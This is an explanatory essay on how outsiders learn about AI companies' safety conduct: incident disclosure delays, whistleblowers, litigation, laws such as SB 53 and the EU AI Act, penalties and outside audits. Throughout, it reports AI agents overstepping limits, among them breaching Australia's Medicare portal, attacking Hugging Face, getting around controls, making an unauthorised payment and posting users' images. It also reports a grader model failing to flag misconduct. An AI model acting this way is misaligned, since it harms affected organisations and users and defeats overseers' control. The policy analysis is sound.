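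### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics about the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs.

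OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. It said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

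Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The government caused some of the delay. The prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, a senior security official at Services Australia had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the system, which is a good reason to wait. But telling a government about an incident isn't the same as telling the public, and officials may also prefer to choose when the public finds out.

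### What the delays show

Each delay includes the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell someone. Slow detection suggests weak monitoring rather than concealment, because a company can't conceal what it hasn't found. A long wait after detection could mean concealment, but it could also mean that the company was conducting an ordinary investigation or treated the incident as a low priority.

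Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it found the breaches. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026), the earliest ones sat in its logs for about three months, and Anthropic then found and announced them within nine days of OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. This suggests that Anthropic was candid once it looked, but also that it could have found the breaches much earlier, since the evidence was in its own records and a search took days. Google's delay can't be divided into time before and after discovery. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says only that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May.

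OpenAI's record is more mixed. It told the public about the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, but the victim had already announced it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. It may have spent some of those 29 days checking what the agent had done, but a short warning doesn't require a finished investigation, and the faulty portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Because OpenAI eventually reported the breach without outside pressure, I think it treated reporting as a low priority rather than trying to conceal what had happened.

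*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) gives further reason to blame weak monitoring. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The four it had just added were all from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. One was the wallet incident in the table, in which a model made an unauthorised payment. In another, an AI model grading the agent's work had not consistently flagged its misconduct. The most recent incident on the page happened on 6 October, so OpenAI found and published it within about ten days. By then it had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and test runs, though public pressure had also grown.

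In September, OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, announced a new internal reporting process, and set itself deadlines (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An Australian official's email gives the targets as six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Such deadlines can shorten only the delay between a company becoming aware of an incident and disclosing it. The reporting deadlines in the European Union's code of practice have the same limit, since they start when a company becomes aware of an incident (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

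### Incidents that nobody has reported

Slow detection makes recent months look safer than they were. If half of all incidents take more than three months to come to light, a company that has disclosed ten incidents from three months ago probably has about ten more to find from that period. A fall in known incidents after June could therefore be real, since OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and tests, or staff may not have found the later ones yet.

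Victims can't fill all of these gaps. Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator noticed intruders, but Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Brinsa also describes 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents had posted on image-hosting sites. Those users had little chance of finding out before OpenAI announced it. When an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's network, there may be no outside victim.

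Counting known incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The count mainly reflects which company published detailed descriptions, though Anthropic's models may misbehave more often than others. Two more cases came from companies that would share them only anonymously.

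### Employees

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than the press (13%), industry regulators (13%), auditors (10%) or the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The same economists later estimated that only a third of corporate frauds come to light. If so, employees expose at most about 6% of all frauds.

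In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. But the prospect of money encouraged employees to come forward. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often gives a whistleblower a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

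Staff at AI companies have tended to have financial incentives to stay silent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from saying it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

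Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat, with Altman's signature on them. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days of the first article, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the agreement. Outsiders could not have known how many critics had been silenced, because the people who signed the agreement couldn't talk about it.

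In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them weren't yet subject to any law. They asked AI companies to agree to four things:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that staff have earned
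- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, with anonymity that staff can verify
- to let current and former staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets employees decide when the other routes have failed. It is also the most important demand when the evidence is confidential. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously.

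OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has since met some of these demands on paper. It forbids retaliation against staff who raise safety or other concerns in good faith, and it offers anonymous ways to raise them. OpenAI promises to handle reports with "care and discretion", which is weaker than anonymity that staff can verify themselves.

With better whistleblower protection, outsiders would still know only part of what happens inside a company. Most employees see the work of only a few teams. The OpenAI staff who dealt with the outage on 5 July didn't yet know about the later attack, and nobody at OpenAI could have disclosed the three June incidents before the company found them. Someone who resigns and calls a company reckless often can't publish the documents behind that judgement, so readers get an informed opinion without the evidence.

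People who speak out are also unlikely to be typical. They may be more worried than their colleagues, have less to lose or have quarrelled with a manager. Those who stay may be less worried, or may just have shares they can't yet sell. A single public resignation, such as the one at Anthropic in September 2026, is therefore weak evidence about a large company.

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 technical staff, and the chance that any one of them resigns with a public warning in a given year is 0.2% at the careful company and 0.6% at the reckless one. At least one person would do so in about 86% of years at the careful company and in nearly every year at the reckless one, so hearing of at least one such resignation barely helps to tell them apart. Exactly six in a year would be about 13 times as likely at the reckless company. That figure assumes that people decide independently, which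 they often don't, since colleagues talk and friends leave together.

An employee's warning is more credible when outsiders can check part of it. Piper's account of the exit agreements was persuasive because she had the documents, so readers did not need to trust the motives of whoever supplied them.

### What litigation brings out

A court can make a company hand over documents that its employees would not dare to publish. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the charitable purpose he had donated to support. The dispute produced some of the best available evidence of what an AI company's leaders said to each other while making promises to the public.

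When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it would be "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI itself published the emails in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed.

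OpenAI did publish its research in 2016, so Sutskever wasn't lying about what it was doing then. But its leaders already expected to stop, and potential recruits would have wanted to know that. No test of OpenAI's published work could have revealed that expectation, and the public learned of it eight years later, after OpenAI had become much more secretive.

SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the case also made public Brockman's private work journals and text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In late 2017 Brockman wrote, in effect, that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and then switched to a for-profit structure three months later, they would have been lying. Musk's side treated the journals as proof of deceit, while OpenAI complained that they were quoted selectively. The passage shows that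 Brockman saw the conflict between the two plans, but not which one he had settled on, because people use journals to weigh options. OpenAI's lawyers also presented evidence that Musk had privately accepted the need for a for-profit arm, so the records complicated both sides' public accounts.

Witnesses also had to answer questions under oath. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had said that Altman would tell different people opposite things. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when Altman was asked whether he was honest, he first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. Murati's description is relevant to how far outsiders should trust Altman's assurances, but it is one former colleague's judgement of his character and doesn't show that any particular statement about safety was false.

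The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had acted lawfully (the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The deadlines for suing fell in 2021 and 2022, depending on the claim (IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*), but Musk said he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. Someone who learns of a broken promise late may lose the chance to have a court judge it.

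Lawsuits are a slow and haphazard way to learn about a company. Someone must have a legal claim and the money to pursue it, and the lawyers look for documents that help their clients, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety. Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's corporate structure, so it could easily have ended without revealing anything about how the company tests its models.

Newer cases are closer to that subject. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. According to Arab News, OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and that outside experts review its policies and ChatGPT's behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is also investigating several AI companies and was preparing orders that could force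 them to hand over documents and testify, according to press reports that Brinsa cites. Unless the companies settle first, these inquiries could bring out much more recent records than Musk's lawsuit did.

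## Disclosure rules and penalties for false statements

A disclosure law, unlike a lawsuit, makes a company report certain facts on a schedule, and penalties give it a reason to report them accurately. Such laws help outsiders only if they cover the facts that matter and someone can detect violations.

### The disclosures that would help most

Experts disagree about what AI companies should disclose. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, experts often ask for concrete evidence, such as benchmark results, survey data, forecasts and the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards, so that outside specialists can evaluate safety claims. In *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025), METR set out specific technical questions that a developer could answer.

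Five disclosures would probably reduce uncertainty most.

| Subject | What the company would publish | What outsiders could then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Any model in internal use that is stronger than its released ones, what it does there, and how staff monitor it | Whether risks are growing before a release |
| Computing power | Chip-hours for its largest training runs and for safety work | The pace of progress, and whether it kept promises such as OpenAI's 20% |
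| Test methods | The model version, tools, number of attempts and danger threshold for each test | Whether a low score means low ability |
| Incidents | When each one happened, when staff found it and when they told anyone, even if it had no outside victim | Whether monitoring is improving |
| Departures from the safety framework | Each exception, the reason for it and who approved it | Whether the framework constrains the company |

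The largest gap in disclosure is internal models, because companies normally publish a system card only when they release a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that companies should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and give outsiders some assurance about unreleased models. It accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security. But a company can disclose that it has a stronger model, and roughly how it uses that model, without explaining how it trained the model or where its defences are weak.

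Developers already have a partial template for disclosing test methods. METR staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their tests are rigorous, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). At that point, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons. A company's departures from its own framework should be the easiest item to publish, since the company writes the rules and approves the exceptions. But companies are unlikely to volunteer these departures because they are embarrassing.

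Companies currently disclose much less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for openness. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored badly. Without them, the average would have been about 46.

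The index measures openness in general, including about training data and environmental impact, so a low score doesn't show that a company is hiding dangers. IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose a great deal, but IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose by disclosing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell to other businesses about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may ask more questions, but with only four companies, one very open company can raise the average a lot. Stanford HAI concluded that openness depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives, which a law can supply.

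### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most detailed American law on the subject. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

These companies have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also have to publish a report with each new frontier model that covers their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card containing this information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the companies have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic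 risk from their internal use of models. SB 53 therefore covers the most useful item in the table, but only state officials receive the summaries, in confidence. Late amendments removed the assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control (Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text).

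Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Mayer Brown (2025) lists categories that include actual harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Most of the agent incidents of 2026 probably don't fit either of these, since nobody is known to have died or been hurt and no reported damage came near $1 billion. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did get around controls before attacking Hugging Face, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone or whether the attack showed such an increase in risk. It would be even harder to show that this category covers the agent that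 got into Australia's Medicare portal.

Starting in January 2027, the office will publish an anonymous, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. The summary will show how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. If Anthropic honestly overlooked the gap in its biological filters, for example, it gave its February rating of "very low" in good faith, but a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have checked.

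California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Legislators had first proposed a maximum of $10 million. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, adds that the law would stop applying if Congress overrode state AI laws.

The whistleblower protection is narrow too. A company may not forbid or punish employees who work on these risks from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. This part of the law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, although public disclosure was one of the main demands in the 2024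 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, and contractors were the people using Anthropic's unfiltered models.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check routinely whether companies comply. An early version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. All three work best after something has visibly gone wrong.

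### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more power and applies to any developer that offers its models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for giving the Commission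 incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if it never misleads the public.

Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for companies to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. The public will see at most summaries of what companies submit.

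### Consumer protection and securities law

Older laws against deception don't mention frontier models, but they can apply to a much wider range of statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive. In a first case, it usually obtains an order against the company, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks the order.

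State laws often allow fines immediately. California's unfair competition law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in deciding how to count violations. If a judge counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. However, these laws normally apply only if the misleading claim matters to consumers. A false statement about ChatGPT's safety for children clearly does, but one about a model that nobody outside the company can use might not.

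Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. Investors can sue over a false statement that a company made knowingly or recklessly, if it affected the price. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, that a company can break the main rule against securities fraud by telling a half-truth, but not by silence alone. A company that publishes three reassuring test results and omits an alarming fourth is therefore in more legal danger than one that publishes nothing. Investors who sue a company over a material falsehood in a prospectus don't have to prove intent. But investors can't sue over a false safety claim that leaves the share price unchanged, even if the claim puts other people in danger.

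### Enforcement so far

Regulators and states have made several serious accusations, all of them untested in court.

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about what a company had meant by its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required those safeguards because the company had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

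The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, 2026, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*). As of 1 October, it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Investigators can use these documents to compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew.

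On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They want fines and court orders against misleading safety claims (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards (TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*).

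OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, according to The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. The company also said that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that the allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That timing would weaken the case for new restrictions, but it would not affect whether earlier statements were true.

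California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to frontier risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

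Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while its public page listed 19 incidents in mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions or dates, and outsiders cannot reconcile them without the full list. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the incidents and answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and is being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

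The complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, and such an order could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. If the case reaches trial, the most useful evidence will probably be what OpenAI's staff knew about that environment when the company made its assurances.

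### Whether the penalties deter

A company can expect to profit from a false statement if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company would gain $10 million from a false statement about its safeguards, perhaps by winning one large customer. If a third of such statements come to light, the proportion that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, a $1 million fine costs the company about $333,000 on average. To remove the expected profit, the fine would have to be at least $30 million, or $60 million if the state could prove only half of the cases it discovered.

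For a company with revenue of $47 billion a year, $1 million is about 0.1% of a week's revenue. The table shows how long such a company would take to bring in the amount of each penalty. It includes Meta's child-safety settlement of August 2026, which Arab News puts at $18 billion.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 34 minutes |
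| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.4 billion | 11 days |
| Meta's settlement | $18 billion | 140 days |

The maximum European fine is less of a threat to a fast-growing company than it appears, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. A false statement to investors could also bring much larger gains. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.1% rise in Anthropic's share price would be worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders.

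A company caught making false statements may lose customers and staff as well as being fined, and if it has misled one regulator, it can expect harder questions from the others. SB 53 may therefore do more good through the documents it requires than through its fines. Once a company has described its safeguards in writing, an employee or a rival can compare the description with the facts, and a state can use any discrepancy in a consumer protection case, where the potential penalties are much larger.

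### How disclosure rules can backfire

A duty to report problems can discourage a company from looking for them. Suppose a search of old logs costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $50 million of losses. The search has an expected value of 0.2 × $50 million − $2 million = $8 million, so the company should do it. Now suppose the company must also report any flaw it finds, and that the report would cost it $60 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected value falls to 0.2 × ($50 million − $60 million) − $2 million = −$4 million, so the company would do better not to search.

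Anthropic searched its records in July 2026 and published the breaches it found, so companies don't always reason this way. A law can also change companies' incentives by requiring them to search, or by treating them more leniently when they report their own failures. The condition in SB 53 that a statement be reasonable may help a little, because a company that deliberately avoided looking would struggle to defend its reassurances.

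Penalties for misleading statements can also make companies say less. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader objects that the ban on such statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 requires companies to publish some things, but interviews and blog posts are optional. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has published his personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to discourage its researchers from doing the same.

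The disclosures companies still have to publish may turn into boilerplate. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so the safest framework makes few promises, all in general terms. Regulators could limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, though detailed rules go out of date quickly in this field.

The objection that disclosure helps rivals applies mainly to capabilities and training methods. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator can later check whether a company used confidentiality to hide something embarrassing.

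### Why stated intentions are hard to prosecute

A false statement of intention can be fraud. In the 1885 English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, a company's directors told the public they were borrowing money to expand the business, but they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen held them liable because the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". But the lender had to prove what the directors intended when they made the statement. A broken promise doesn't prove this by itself, because people change their minds.

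To show that OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment was fraudulent, a prosecutor would need something like an email from that July in which the people responsible said they didn't expect to keep it. A company that intended to keep a promise and later found it too expensive would leave no such email. It can also be hard to say whose intention counts. The executive who announced the pledge might have been sincere while a colleague who controlled the chips had other plans.

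Under American securities law, listed companies generally aren't liable to private investors for a plan or forecast if they labelled it as such and gave meaningful warnings about what could change it. This protection doesn't cover the prospectus for a company's first public sale of shares, so Anthropic has more legal freedom to describe its plans now than it had in its own prospectus.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which avoids the question of intent. But a company can change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. So it could lawfully withdraw a promise to pause shortly before keeping that promise would cost it money.

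Legislators would do better to require regular reports on what companies have done. If the law had required OpenAI to report its safety teams' chip-hours each year, a prosecutor could have checked the figure against the company's computing records without having to prove what anyone intended in 2023.

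## How an outside audit works

A disclosure law can make a company report its incidents or its spending on safety, but someone still has to check the report against the company's records. An outside auditor can do this and publish a conclusion while the records stay private. Even if the auditor is honest and able, the value of that conclusion depends on the terms of the audit: who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, whom the auditor may interview, who sets the questions, who controls publication and how long the finding stays valid.

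### Choosing and paying the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. In their January 2026 proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues point out that paying auditors the same fee whatever they find removes only part of this pressure. An auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is critical. They cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

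In other industries, a client often counts as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. An auditor with equal contracts from six frontier developers and no other work would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need a seventh client to get below 15%, and there are hardly that many companies at the frontier. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take work elsewhere.

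The proposal favors having someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. Insurers, business customers, or a fund run by a regulator or an industry body could pay instead. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence of how well any of these arrangements works, and the proposal doesn't choose between them.

An auditor can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The consulting firm Accenture works with Anthropic to promote its tools to other businesses, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, evaluates Anthropic's models. Accenture's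 and Anthropic's press releases about the evaluations didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

### What the auditor may see and ask

An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one part of a company and wrongly apply it to the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the main product may be well controlled while staff use an internal model with much wider permissions. The auditor may test a version with different filters from the one customers get. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still carry them out in small steps when it works as an agent. Good security around a public product doesn't stop a thief from copying the model weights from the company's training computers and running the model without the product's filters.

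Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model requests and read its answers, as any customer can. With gray-box access they can also see some of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access they can examine all of them, including the weights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes an early example of the limits of black-box access. ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, said it couldn't reliably judge GPT-4's risky abilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (extra training to change a model's behaviour).

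Even an auditor with generous access may not know whether the company has handed over everything. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The gaps may have been innocent, but if the auditors had kept to their original schedule, they would have based their conclusions on less complete data.

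Documents can also overwhelm an auditor. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, it received internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Interviews work less well if the company decides who attends. In October 2026, AI companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) to prevent leaks. An observer might also discourage staff from speaking frankly, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews.

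A company can also influence the result by limiting the questions or the time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, write down what would count as success before they see the results, and widen the inquiry if they find anything unexpected. But evaluators often have to cut their plans to fit a launch date. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

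### Publication and expiry

Suppose outsiders carry out ten reviews and four are critical. If the companies block publication of three of the critical ones, the public sees seven reviews, one of them critical. Each published review may be accurate, but together they give too favourable a picture.

Redaction is less drastic than a veto, but it can do similar damage if the company removes the evidence for an important conclusion. At least one contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. A company can also leave evidence out of its own report before the reviewer starts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no redactions for METR to judge, but relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR didn't assess whether leaving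 this material out was appropriate.

Evaluators may soften their own reports too. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, redactions aside, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they hadn't wanted to deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. The concern is sensible, and every evaluator that depends on invitations will share it.

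Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

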